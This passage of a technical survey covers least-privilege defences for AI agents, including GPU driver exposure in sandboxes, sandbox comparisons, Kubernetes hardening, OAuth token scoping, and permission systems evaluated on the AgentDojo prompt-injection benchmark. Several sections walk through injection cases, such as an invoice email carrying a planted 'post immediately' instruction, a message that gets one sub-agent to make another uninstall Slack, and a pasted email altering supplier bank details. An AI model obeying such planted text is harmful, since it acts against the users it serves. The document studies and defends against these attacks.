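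gVisor does some of this for GPUs. It copies each structure and translates the memory addresses and file references inside it. To do so it must know the exact layout of every structure, and NVIDIA can change these layouts with any driver release, so gVisor supports only selected driver versions. It then passes the request to the real driver on the host. gVisor's documentation is frank about what remains unchecked. It verifies that a request code is on the list, but doesn't validate the memory buffers that the GPU will use, and a flaw in the driver code behind a permitted request is still exposed.

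Landlock's control over `ioctl` is coarser because it can allow or forbid device requests on a particular file, but doesn't distinguish one request from another. It also applies only to files that a program opens after the restriction begins, so a program that has already opened the GPU keeps its full access.

Flaws in GPU drivers are serious because of the work the drivers do inside the kernel. *Glider* (Amiri Sani, Zhong and Wallach, 2014) describes a driver that starts up the card, manages its memory and instructions for each program, and keeps programs apart. A GPU can also read and write the server's main memory directly. A hardware unit called the IOMMU can restrict the GPU to the parts it is allowed to use, if trusted software sets the unit up correctly.

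Amiri Sani and colleagues tried to reduce this exposure by moving the management work out of the kernel into an ordinary library. This cut the trusted code by about 35% and its attack surface by about 84% for one AMD Radeon card, and by 38% and 90% for an Intel GPU. The hardware is long obsolete and the study didn't include NVIDIA cards, but the results suggest that much of a driver's exposed interface isn't needed to isolate programs from each other.

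A sandboxed program with GPU access can send requests to a large driver in the host's kernel, so claims that a sandbox can add a GPU without weakening security need careful reading. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime lets me give an AI agent GPU access* (2026) promotes the company's OpenShell product by arguing that file, network and system-call rules all stay active when the user turns on GPU access. That may well be true, but the program still gains access to the driver. Whoever runs the server can limit the request codes, install driver updates promptly and keep the GPU away from code that doesn't need it.

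### Three boundaries

A process sandbox, a container with a user-space kernel and a small virtual machine differ mainly in which kernel the confined program talks to.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a process sandbox for code that AI agents run on a developer's own computer, which holds private keys and source code. Such code may start dozens of times a minute, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds each time is noticeable. The developer also often lacks root access. Sandlock therefore needs neither root nor a container image.

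Sandlock enforces each rule at the earliest point where the system can decide it reliably. Rules that don't depend on what the program does later, such as readable directories and forbidden system calls, go into Landlock and seccomp before the program starts. Decisions that depend on run-time information go to a supervisor. For instance, when the program tries to connect to a network address, seccomp pauses the call, and the supervisor copies the address, checks it against a list and makes the connection itself. If neither layer can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock denies the operation. It also refuses to start on kernels older than Linux 6.12, instead of silently dropping protections.

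The supervisor can tighten the rules during a run. An agent may need the network to install packages but not to run the tests that follow, so the supervisor can withdraw network access when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on program names to stop an attacker, who can rename or rewrite a tool, so a name is useful only as a signal to tighten the other rules.

The Sandlock measurements come from one laptop-class machine. A trivial command took about 6 ms in Sandlock, roughly 5 ms more than without it. Docker, the best-known container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the noise, while Docker reached about 76% of the unconfined speed. Supervision slowed network traffic, with a short exchange of messages taking 55 microseconds instead of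 20. The added delay is negligible beside a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

Sandlock also passed all ten of the developers' checks, such as denying access to a file outside the permitted directories. These checks show that the rules work as written, but none was an attempt to break out of the sandbox. The evaluation also included no GPU program. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats they address. They concede that control groups limit memory more reliably than their supervisor does, and they recommend small virtual machines for running hostile code from many customers.

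gVisor adds a second kernel. A confined program's system calls go to this kernel, which runs as an ordinary process and carries out most of the work itself. When it needs the host's kernel, a seccomp filter limits the calls it can make. An attacker usually has to break gVisor's kernel first and then find a flaw behind that narrow filter. The GPU is the exception, because permitted driver requests go through to the host.

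Kata Containers run each workload in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, so an attacker who breaks that kernel must still escape from the virtual machine. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes how the host can give the virtual machine a whole GPU. A placeholder driver called `vfio-pci` takes over the card on the host, and the regular driver runs inside the virtual machine. A flaw in the regular driver then exposes the virtual machine's kernel before the host's, though the host still depends on the IOMMU to confine the card. With this setup, other workloads on the server can't share the card in the ordinary way.

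| | Process sandbox (Sandlock) | gVisor | Kata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that handles the program's calls | the host's | gVisor's own, with limited calls to the host's | a separate Linux kernel |
| Start-up | about 6 ms | about 200 ms | about 100 ms for Firecracker, similar technology |
| Running cost | almost none for fixed rules | highest for programs that make many system calls | some loss of speed, especially in network-heavy work |
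| GPU driver | in the host's kernel | in the host's kernel, behind a list of request codes | in the virtual machine's kernel |

The start-up figures come from Wang and Zheng, who report benchmarks only for Sandlock and Docker, so the others are rough guides. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives a start-up time in the "low hundreds of milliseconds" for Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines. Overhead while running depends heavily on the workload. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) found that a web server was slower under Kata than in a standard container at almost every file size. A model that spends most of its time calculating on the GPU may slow down much less, and the gVisor project describes its overhead for such work as negligible.

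Setting up the boundary takes only part of the start-up time. *Readie* (2026) attributes much of the delay in existing code sandboxes to loading libraries and data sets, and proposes starting them from memory snapshots that already contain both. If this works widely, speed will become a weaker reason to choose the thinner boundary.

Convenience may matter as much as speed. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports a survey of 68 people who used AI coding agents, fewer than 40% of whom ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal and university networks and treats the result as anecdotal. If it is roughly right, the most useful sandbox for many people is the strongest one they will keep switched on.

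### A hardened Kubernetes sandbox

Companies that run many containers often manage them with Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts containers across a group of machines in units called pods. Each pod holds one or more containers. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives a full configuration for a sandbox in which an agent can run code it has generated.

| Setting | Effect |
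|---|---|
| `runtimeClassName: gvisor` | runs the pod on gVisor's kernel; Microsoft's service uses Kata instead |
| `automountServiceAccountToken: false` | keeps out the token for Kubernetes' own API, which pods otherwise receive by default |
| `runAsNonRoot: true` | prevents the container from running as root |
| `seccompProfile: RuntimeDefault` | applies the container software's standard system-call filter |
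| image named by its digest | runs one exact image, identified by a fingerprint of its contents |
| `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` | stops a program from gaining more privilege than the one that started it |
| `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` | prevents changes to the container's own files |
| `capabilities: drop ALL` | removes every separate root power |
| resource limits | allow one processor core, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary storage |
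| `/workspace` volume | provides one writable directory of up to 512 MiB, which disappears with the pod |

The configuration gives the pod no GPU, which suits most generated code and avoids the driver problem. The standard seccomp filter must support many kinds of software, so it permits more system calls than any one program needs. Podala Narasimha also wants each session to have a new sandbox, because a reused one can carry data or planted instructions from one user to the next.

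Separate rules control network access. The sandbox normally has no access to the outside network. The agent that controls it can reach a gateway for its tools, the model's API and the service that translates host names into addresses. The rules identify hosts by name because their addresses change. But in the example, the agent may look up any name, and a lookup carries a small amount of text to outside servers. Limiting lookups to the permitted names would close most of that gap.

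The three largest cloud providers differ in how much of this they supply. According to Podala Narasimha, Google offers managed gVisor sandboxes and Microsoft offers managed Kata sandboxes, and both can filter traffic by host name. Amazon's Kubernetes service has neither built in, so its customers must install and update the parts themselves. The paper relies on hypothetical attacks and reports no measurements, so it supports the logic of the settings but doesn't show how many attacks they would stop or how much they would slow a company's software.

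### The invoice assistant's kernel profile

The invoice assistant runs the same software every day, which makes its profile short:

| Kernel resource | Permitted | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Files to read and execute | the assistant's own program and the system libraries it uses | Landlock |
| Files to read only | the model file, the token file and a few settings | Landlock |
| Files to read and write | the assistant's working directory | Landlock |
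| Outgoing network | the mail API and the accounting API, on port 443, and lookups of those two names | firewall or proxy, with Landlock for the port |
| Incoming network | none | firewall |
| Devices | `/dev/nvidiactl`, `/dev/nvidia-uvm`, `/dev/nvidia0` and harmless standard devices such as `/dev/null` | control groups and file permissions |
| Driver calls | the request codes that the model uses | seccomp |
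| Processes | the assistant and its PDF converter, up to a fixed number | Landlock and control groups |
| Memory and processor time | fixed limits | control groups |
| Root powers | none, and no way to gain any | dropped capabilities |

The assistant may connect only to the two API hosts. It doesn't need an outside model service because the model runs on the server. Some suppliers send links to their invoices instead of attachments. The assistant can't follow these links without a much wider network rule, so it leaves those messages for the clerk.

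The PDF converter should have its own sandbox because it processes files from strangers, which makes it the part most likely to be attacked. It only needs to receive a file and return text, so it can run with no network, no GPU and no access to the tokens. gVisor or Kata would suit it well, because a delay of a fraction of a second per invoice hardly matters and neither has to deal with the GPU. Wang and Zheng recommend the same kind of separation between stages, but note that a compromised stage can still pass false data to the next one. An attacker who controls the converter could change the amount on an invoice, so the clerk still needs to check the draft.

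The main process still combines network access, tokens and the GPU. The company could split it again, running the model in a process with no network access and handling API connections in another that can't use the GPU. A flaw in the GPU driver would then be harder to reach from the process that handles API connections.

This profile can't restrict the assistant to the Invoices folder, however carefully the company writes it, because every folder in the mailbox is behind the same host name and the kernel handles only encrypted traffic to that host. The same host may also serve other customers, so an attacker with an account there could receive stolen data through a permitted connection. The kernel can limit which services the assistant contacts, but the assistant's tokens and the services' own checks determine what it may do there.

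## How are an AI system's rights to APIs, tools and data kept small?

Within the mail and accounting services, the company can narrow the invoice assistant's rights at five levels:

| Level | What it limits | For the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | which tools the model can see | `read_message` and `create_draft` |
| Step | whether a tool may run now | a draft only after reading a message |
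| Arguments | the values in a call | an amount that appears in the message |
| Returned data | how much comes back | one message and its attachment, not earlier correspondence |
| Delegation | what a sub-agent or helper program receives | one PDF file for the converter, and no tokens |

Some popular frameworks for building agents limit which tools an agent has but don't, by default, check that each call is authorised, with its actual arguments, before running it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found this in LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. Unless the developer adds a check, an agent that needs a payment tool for one bill can also use it to pay somebody else. Mellafe Zuvic proposes a gate that applies fixed rules to every call and blocks any call it can't authorise.

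### What a token can carry

OAuth is the usual standard for letting a program act on a user's account without knowing the user's password. The user approves a list of permissions, called scopes, and an authorization server issues a token for them. Scopes are coarse, and as *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out, a scope can allow an agent to transfer money but can't limit it to sending $100 to Bob.

Mail scopes have a similar weakness, since a typical read scope opens the whole mailbox. The company can instead give the assistant its own mail account and share only the Invoices folder with that account. If the mail service doesn't support that, the company can have invoices delivered to a mailbox that holds nothing else.

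Tokens can also expire quickly, which limits how long a stolen one works. In *SafeHarness* (2026), each tool has a separate token that expires and covers a fixed number of calls. If twelve invoices are waiting, the assistant might get twelve uses of `create_draft`, so an attacker who took over the run couldn't flood the accounting system with false entries.

A token should also show who is acting for whom. If the assistant uses the clerk's token, the accounting system can identify only the clerk. If it uses its own, the system can't identify whom the assistant is acting for. With an OAuth extension called token exchange (RFC 8693), the runtime presents both tokens to the authorization server, which can return a new one that names both the clerk and the assistant. The server can give the new token fewer permissions than the clerk's, but the standard doesn't require this. *Secure agent tool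 usage*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends carrying both identities through to every authorisation decision.

Another extension, rich authorization requests (RFC 9396), replaces a bare scope with a structured description of what the program may do, such as one action on one resource, and could express "$100 to Bob". *Beyond OAuth* objects that every call would then need its own authorisation, so the user would again have to confirm each step. The paper instead proposes PAuth, which authorises a whole task at once and checks calls against fixed rules. The objection matters less for the invoice assistant, because one description ("create draft entries") covers all its calls to the accounting system.

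### One request, from the clerk to the accounting API

Suppose the clerk clicks "Enter new invoices". The runtime exchanges her token and its own for one with these contents:

| Field | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | the clerk | shows whose authority the call uses |
| `act` | the invoice assistant | shows who is acting for her |
| `aud` | the accounting API | tells other services to reject the token |
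| `exp` | five minutes from now | ends the token's life |
| `authorization_details` | type `ledger_entry`, action `create_draft` | limits the token to one operation |

The runtime keeps this token out of the model's context. The model then reads an emailed invoice for €1,240 from a paper supplier. The email also contains a planted instruction to post the entry immediately. The model proposes two calls.

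The assistant first calls `create_draft(supplier="Halden Paper", amount=1240)`. The runtime confirms that the tool is on the list, that the assistant has read a message, and that the message contains the amount. The accounting API then checks the token's signature, audience, expiry and permitted action. It creates the draft and returns only the draft's number.

The model also generates the call `post_entry(draft=881)`. The runtime refuses it because this tool isn't on the list. If a bug let the call through, the API would still reject it, because the token covers only drafts. The clerk may post entries herself, but she hasn't passed that right on. The API checks only the rights in this token and ignores the clerk's other rights, which prevents the confused-deputy problem that Hardy described.

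A false invoice for €1,240 would pass all of these checks, so the clerk still has to review the draft.

### Systems that decide the rights for each task

Unlike the invoice assistant, a general-purpose agent needs new rules for each task, and researchers have proposed several ways to produce them. Many tests of these methods use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in office work, team chat, travel and banking, with malicious instructions planted in the data the agent reads.

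**MiniScope** builds on the scopes that services already publish. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, treat each scope as a group of tool calls, and treat a group that supports more calls as more sensitive. When the agent submits a plan, an integer program (an optimisation over yes-or-no choices) finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers it. In simplified form, let xₛ be 1 if the system requests scope s and 0 otherwise, and let cₛ be the scope's sensitivity. The program then minimises

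Σ cₛxₛ, subject to Σ xₛ ≥ 1 for each planned call, where the second sum runs over the scopes that allow that call.

MiniScope asks the user to approve any scopes that the agent's plan needs and that haven't already been granted. A proxy between the agent and the services holds the real credentials and rejects calls outside the approved scopes. The proxy's check is reliable, but a hijacked agent can submit a plan that needs more access, and the user then has to notice. MiniScope also doesn't stop extra calls within an approved scope, so an agent allowed to send one email can send others.

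**SEAgent** applies mandatory access control, which SELinux also uses, to agents. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) label every tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. A monitor records information flows between tools and agents as a graph and checks each new call against hand-written rules. The main rule blocks write and execute calls of moderate or high sensitivity after the agent has read unfiltered outside content. If no rule matches, the monitor allows the call, whereas a fail-safe default would deny it.

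If the company labels `create_draft` as moderately sensitive, the main rule blocks the invoice assistant's whole job, because every draft it creates follows an email from outside. With a low-sensitivity label, the rule no longer stops drafts that result from planted instructions. The company would therefore need to add conditions on the tool's arguments, which SEAgent's rules can also examine.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules, such as "allow `send_slack_msg` when the recipient is alice". Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and the list of tools, then proposes changes as the agent learns more.

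A solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, compares each proposed policy with the current one. If the proposed policy allows only calls that the current policy already allows, the change is a narrowing, and the system applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. The set of calls the agent may make therefore can't grow without approval, even if planted text has altered the output of the model that proposes the changes. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of updates were expansions.

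*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) first establishes which tools an agent actually has. It searches the agent's code for tools, sends the agent prompts that should trigger each one, and inspects the resulting calls. Across 500 test agents, this found 99.7% of the tools and reported none that didn't exist. The system then labels each tool low-risk or high-risk, and by default it treats any tool that makes lasting changes as high-risk.

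At each step, AgenTRIM limits the agent's access based on which tools it proposes to use. If all are low-risk, the agent keeps access to every low-risk tool. If all are high-risk, it gets only those it proposed. If the proposal is mixed, only the low-risk calls can go ahead. The filter therefore won't stop a hijacked agent that proposes a single malicious payment. Stopping it depends on a second language model, which decides whether to allow each high-risk call based on a short summary of the task's progress. The summary draws on the outputs of earlier tools, so text planted in those outputs could still influence the decision.

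**Sapien** controls the order of calls as well as their content. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, have a language model write a policy before the agent reads any outside data. For the invoice assistant, it might look like this:

```
( read_message@msg . create_draft(amount=PREDICATE(in_message)) )*
```

The dot means "followed by", and the star allows any number of repetitions. `@msg` stores what each call returned, and `in_message` is a short piece of code that checks whether the proposed amount appears in the latest message. The agent can't create a draft before reading a message or create two drafts from the same message. An ordinary list of permitted tools can't express these restrictions because it permits the same tools regardless of what has already happened.

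Some properties are too vague for code to check, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. Sapien can ask a language model to judge them, giving it only the relevant texts. If an attacker fools that model, the rules on order, tools and recipients still apply.

### What the test results mean

| System | Who writes the policy | Where the check happens | Security result | Effect on ordinary tasks |
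|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | a solver, from published scopes; the user approves | proxy between agent and services | no call runs outside approved scopes | 1–6% slower; users had to confirm 18–60% of the time in a simulation |
| SEAgent | people | monitor around agents and tools | AgentDojo attack success fell from 39.1% to 0% | task success about the same, on other benchmarks |
| Progent | a language model, with optional fixed rules from people | between agent and tools | attack success of 1.0% on AgentDojo (39.9% without Progent) and 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB (70.3% without) | task success largely unchanged |
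| AgenTRIM | a built-in rule and risk labels | wrapper around the agent | lowest attack success in its AgentDojo comparison | higher task success than the unprotected agent |
| Sapien | a language model | between agent and tools | blocked 93–95% of AgentDojo attacks | 1–5 fewer of 97 tasks completed |

Sapien was tested differently from Progent and SEAgent, so its figures don't mean that it is weaker. Shi and colleagues, like Ji and colleagues, counted how often planted instructions succeeded, which depends partly on how easily the instructions fool the agent's model. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controls the agent and that every language-model check on untrusted data fails. They then asked whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal.

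Under these assumptions, a plain list of allowed tools alone blocks 83–87% of AgentDojo attacks, evidently because most of them need a tool that the task doesn't. For Toolathlon, which has longer tasks in realistic software, Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212 attacks that use the same tools as the task. The tool list blocked 32.4% of these, and Sapien blocked 64.6%. Success on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that a system can control how an agent uses a tool it needs.

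The Progent result also needs careful interpretation. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee had no effect in that test. The 1.0% attack success rate shows that the model writing the policies rarely proposed a harmful expansion. When a person reviewed the policies, attack success fell to zero. The agent in the main test used GPT-4o, an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate was only 6.8% without any protection, and Progent reduced it to 0.5%.

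Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's security and task success on different benchmarks, so it is unclear how many AgentDojo tasks the same rules would block. One AgentDojo task is to carry out a to-do list that arrives by email, and the rule against acting on unfiltered content might well block it.

Sapien's main drawback is that it slows tasks down. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, writing the policy took 148 seconds on average for a Toolathlon task, and the whole task took 679 seconds instead of 548. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took about two-thirds of the running time. A company with a fixed task, such as reading invoices, could avoid nearly all of this delay by reusing one policy.

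### Working out rights from a request

A system that derives rights from a user's request has to interpret the request correctly. Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the smallest sufficient permissions, and found that proprietary models got 70–83% right and open models 20–34%. Newer models may do better, but Tiffany and colleagues still found policies that were too broad or too narrow. Some named the right folder but not the right file, so an attacker could change other files in the folder. Another used the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database entry was "London Luxury", which blocked a legitimate task.

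Even perfect interpretation can't turn a vague request such as "handle my inbox" into a precise access policy. If a user asks an agent to "reply to Bob" and an attacker has also written under the name Bob, a policy based on the request permits a reply to either.

Manipulated requests are harder to guard against. Progent and Sapien keep outside data away from the model that writes the first policy, so a planted email can't reach it directly. But both systems treat the user's request as trustworthy. Suppose the clerk pastes a supplier's email into her request and writes "please deal with this", and the email says that the supplier's bank details have changed. The email is then part of the request, and the policy may grant the right to edit supplier records. Zhu and colleagues do allow for pasted attacks, but they rely on approval by the user, who didn't notice anything wrong when pasting the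 text.

Users sometimes tell an agent to follow instructions stored elsewhere, such as the tasks on an online to-do list. Sapien first lets the agent only read the list, then writes further rules based on its contents. This is more restrictive than allowing every tool from the start, but anyone who can edit the list can add a malicious task. In their security test, Tiffany and colleagues treated any rules written from attacker-controlled text as if they permitted every tool.

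Progent's policy updates raise a similar concern because they also use data that the agent has read. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results could lead the update mechanism to relax the policy's restrictions. The solver detects such a change, but this helps only if whoever decides whether to allow the change rejects it.

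The best protection is a fixed limit on rights that no request can raise. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a maximum set of rights for each job role with a classifier that selects rights for the current task and a list of forbidden combinations. Progent similarly lets an organisation set fixed prohibitions that task-specific rules can't override. If the company forbids changes to supplier records, the email the clerk pasted can't give the system that right, however the model interprets it. A limit doesn't prevent misuse of the rights it allows, so it works best when the job is narrow. The invoice assistant can be limited to exactly the rights it needs, so there is no need to interpret requests to select its rights.

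### Passing rights to sub-agents

Some agents divide a task among sub-agents, each with its own instructions and tools. To be safe, a sub-agent should get no right that its parent lacks and, where possible, only the rights that its part of the task needs. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this rule to coding agents. Before the agent reads any code or tool output, the software predicts which rights the whole task needs and sets them as an upper limit. The main agent requests rights for each sub-agent it creates, and the rights the sub-agent receives must fall within that limit. Text planted in the code can influence what the main agent requests, but it can't raise the limit.

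A sub-agent with narrow rights can get around them by asking another sub-agent to act. Ji and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read new text messages. One message contains an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall Slack. The messaging agent has no right to remove software, but it forwards the instruction to the settings agent, which does. A check on the settings agent's rights alone would allow the call. SEAgent's graph connects the message to the proposed uninstallation, so SEAgent's rules can block the call.

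Shi and colleagues suggest either one policy for a whole group of agents or a separate policy for each agent. A single policy is simpler when all the agents work for the same person, while separate policies suit agents that have different users or very different rights.

### Privilege as part of the plan

In most of these systems, the agent makes a plan and something else decides which parts to allow. In the elastic scheme of Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, the agent borrows rights for limited periods. As part of its planning, it considers which rights each possible plan needs and for how long.

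A simple version would give each right r a weight wᵣ and choose the plan with the lowest value of

effort + λ Σ wᵣtᵣ,

where tᵣ is the time for which the agent holds the right, and λ expresses how much the owner values low privilege compared with speed. If write access has a weight of 5, holding it for six minutes adds 30λ and holding it for twenty adds 100λ. The agent then has a reason to do its reading first and request write access late.

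The weights would be hard to set, because how dangerous a right is depends on which other rights the agent holds. The planner also reads untrusted text, and an attacker who controls that text can make the planner ignore the weights. The owner's limits therefore still need to be enforced outside the model.

### One entrance for every call

The opposing design checks each request as it arrives instead of predicting what a task will need. Agents send every request for a system function through a single gateway, which allows or denies it and records the decision. Programs use system calls to reach the kernel in a similar way.

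*AgentKernel* (2026) describes a system that limits access separately for each tool call. When an agent calls a tool, fixed rules compare the tool, file paths, commands and network domains with the agent's limits. The check takes less than a millisecond and uses no language model. A privileged program then lists the files and network addresses that this one call may use, and loads the list into small monitoring programs in the kernel. If the tool or any program it starts goes outside the list, the system pauses it. Afterwards, another component compares the planned actions with the actual ones.

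Deciding at the time of the call lets the entrance use current information, such as that the company blocked a supplier a minute ago, and gives an administrator one place to change the rules. It also avoids granting rights for steps the agent never takes.

A flaw in the entrance exposes every function it offers, because it must be able to carry out all of them. It could also become a confused deputy, because it uses its own broad rights on behalf of agents that have few. Noyan favours the other approach, arguing that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however clever its reasoning. The entrance also needs information about the task. It can easily detect a forbidden domain, but it can't determine whether a payment is appropriate without some account of what the user wanted.

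The two designs work well together. The invoice assistant's firewall could allow connections only to a gateway, which would hold the tokens and check each call. If those tokens covered only the Invoices folder and draft entries, a flaw in the gateway would expose little more than the assistant needs.

### Limiting the data itself

An agent can have the right tools and still receive too much data. A mail API may return a whole conversation when the agent needs only one invoice, and the runtime can remove the rest before it reaches the model. An agent can also send a tool more data than necessary. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that intercepts tool calls and removes personal information they don't need. Its tests covered 90 scenarios, but they simulated the models' behaviour by altering prewritten calls, so they provide little evidence of how much real agents overshare.

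Limiting each call doesn't limit how much an AI system can access in total. An assistant that may read only one message per call can still read ten years of correspondence over many calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies limiting this kind of accumulation as one of the main unsolved problems. A quota on calls helps, though it has to be high enough for the busiest day.

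The form of the data matters too. Older voice assistants transcribe a recording and give the text to a language model, whereas newer audio models process the sound directly. The sound also carries clues to the speaker's identity and emotions, which a task such as booking a table doesn't need. In *The Model Hears You*, He, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should apply least privilege when deciding how much of this information a model receives. A transcript is enough for many tasks, but an application that teaches pronunciation needs the sound.

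*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) proves that a machine-learning system cannot, in general, do this filtering automatically by turning each input into a set of numbers that is useful for one task and reveals nothing else. Let X be the input, Y the correct answer for the task, and Z the learned representation (the set of numbers), which the system computes from X alone. The theorem assumes that no input completely rules out any answer, so P(Y = y | X = x) > 0 for every x and y.

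The representation's usefulness is the factor by which seeing Z improves someone's chance of guessing Y. Its leakage is the largest factor by which Z improves the chance of guessing any other attribute of the data, for someone who already knows Y. Under the assumption, the leakage is at least as large as the usefulness. For example, an invoice might be equally likely to belong to either of two categories. If Z raises the chance of guessing the right one from 50% to 90%, its usefulness is 1.8, so its leakage is at least 1.8.

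This is because knowing the answer doesn't rule out any input. Z has to differ between inputs to be useful, and those differences reveal something about the input even to someone who knows the answer. Better training can't remove this, because the result doesn't depend on how the system learned the representation.

The theorem covers every possible attribute, including ones that nobody cares about, so a company may still be able to hide particular facts, such as a supplier's name, while keeping the representation useful. But if the company sends an outside service learned representations of its invoices, it can't assume that they reveal only the category. It has to decide which facts must stay hidden and test whether someone can recover them.

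## Which software components can be removed from an AI system?

The PDF converter runs in its own sandbox, but the invoice assistant's main process still loads many other libraries, and each runs with that process's rights. A flaw in any of them can expose the mail token, even if it is in a function the assistant never uses. The company can reduce this risk by removing code the assistant doesn't need.

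Code that most users never needed has caused serious security failures. *MergeShuffle* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2026) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The faulty code belonged to an optional "heartbeat" feature, which few people needed but every copy included. Libraries tend to grow this way because their developers want to attract as many users as possible, while each user needs only a few features. In a survey the paper cites, programs on Ubuntu Desktop used about 5% of the standard C library on average, and the highest share was 18%, for a media player.

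### Why AI systems carry so much unused code

A machine-learning framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow contains code for training and running many kinds of model. A company that runs one finished model doesn't need the training code, but it usually gets that code anyway because the framework comes as one package. The framework's libraries also include versions of the same code for several generations of GPU.

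Containers add to the software in an AI system. A developer usually builds a container image by adding a layer of files to an existing image, and the new image inherits everything in the layers below. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) describes a TensorFlow image with 39 layers. Each package the developer installs also brings in the packages it depends on.

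Developers can avoid much of a container image's size by installing less, because most of it comes from what the project adds to the starting image. Jebari, Ksontini and colleagues (2026), in *ML in a Box*, tried to build images from 1,803 recipes in open-source machine-learning projects, and 41% of the builds succeeded. The median image was 17.25 GB for training and 1.72 GB for inference. The starting image made up 16–21% of the final size, and the project's additions made up the rest. Some of the projects had reduced the size by making separate images for machines with and without a GPU, or by keeping the model file outside the image.

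### Fifteen containers before and after

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a container a single job uses. They tested 15 containers with software from 2020 to 2022, based on official TensorFlow and PyTorch images and on NVIDIA images. Each container ran one job, either training, fine-tuning or serving a particular model, such as the language model BERT or the image classifier ResNet.

The researchers ran each job and recorded its system calls, which show the files it opened. A tool called Cimplifier then kept those files and deleted the rest. The researchers had to modify Cimplifier first because it missed some file accesses in complex jobs. Another tool, DockerSlim, deleted GPU libraries that the containers needed.

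The researchers counted known vulnerabilities in the original container with Grype, a scanner that checks a container's software against public databases. For each vulnerability, they then checked whether the affected files were still in the reduced container. A second scan would have been unreliable because Grype identifies packages from operating-system records that Cimplifier may have deleted, so a container could appear clean while still containing faulty code.

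Four of the containers show the range of results:

| Job | Size (GB) | Share of size removed | Known vulnerabilities | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune BERT, PyTorch | 8.52 → 1.74 | 80% | 390 → 20 | 4 → 3 |
| Fine-tune BERT, TensorFlow (NVIDIA image) | 11.30 → 2.74 | 76% | 2,611 → 897 | 41 → 27 |
| Serve ResNet, TensorFlow | 8.43 → 3.92 | 53% | 887 → 8 | 0 → 0 |
| Train Mask R-CNN, TensorFlow | 6.34 → 4.04 | 36% | 1,612 → 425 | 13 → 12 |

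Unused files made up 36–80% of each container's size and contained 66–99% of its known vulnerabilities. In 13 of the 15 containers, they took up more than half the space. cuDNN, an NVIDIA library for neural networks, takes up about 1.55 GB, but several jobs used little more than one 155 KB file from it.

The researchers then repeated one training job, one fine-tuning job and one serving job in the reduced containers. Accuracy did not change, and running times stayed the same to within a few minutes. The smaller containers were also faster to download and start, and in one case the time fell from 216 seconds to 59.

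The exact percentages may not apply to current images, whose packages and known flaws have changed since 2022.

### How much the removed vulnerabilities matter

An attacker may have no way to reach a vulnerability in an unused file. In the container that serves ResNet, 462 of the 887 vulnerabilities were in a single package, `linux-libc-dev`, which contains header files that compilers read when they build programs. Header files don't run, and a container that serves a finished model normally has nothing to compile, so deleting them lowers the vulnerability count much more than it improves security.

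Most of the critical vulnerabilities remained. Across all 15 containers, the published vulnerability counts add up to a 76% fall, from 19,977 to 4,713, but critical vulnerabilities fall by only 21%, from 250 to 197. These totals count some flaws several times because some containers share an image. Even so, the headline figure of "up to 99%" seems to make removal look more effective than it is.

The vulnerability counts also leave out flaws that nobody has found. Machine-learning packages made up most of the containers' size but had very few reported vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that security researchers may have examined these packages less. If so, deleting a gigabyte of unused GPU code may remove real flaws without changing the count.

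Attackers may reach code that the system's owner never uses. Most owners of servers with the Heartbleed flaw had no use for the heartbeat feature, but anyone who could connect to such a server could trigger it. An attacker who has broken into a container can also use any program left there, such as a command shell or a download tool. It makes sense to start by removing unused general-purpose tools and unused code that processes outside input. Header files are a lower priority.

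### Unused code inside libraries

Cimplifier keeps a whole library if a job opens it, even if the job needs only a few functions. In *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025), two of the same researchers present Negativa-ML, a tool that records which CPU functions and GPU routines a job uses, then removes the others from the library file. Because some of NVIDIA's libraries are closed-source, the tool identifies the GPU routines in use by intercepting the driver call that looks up each one by name before its first use.

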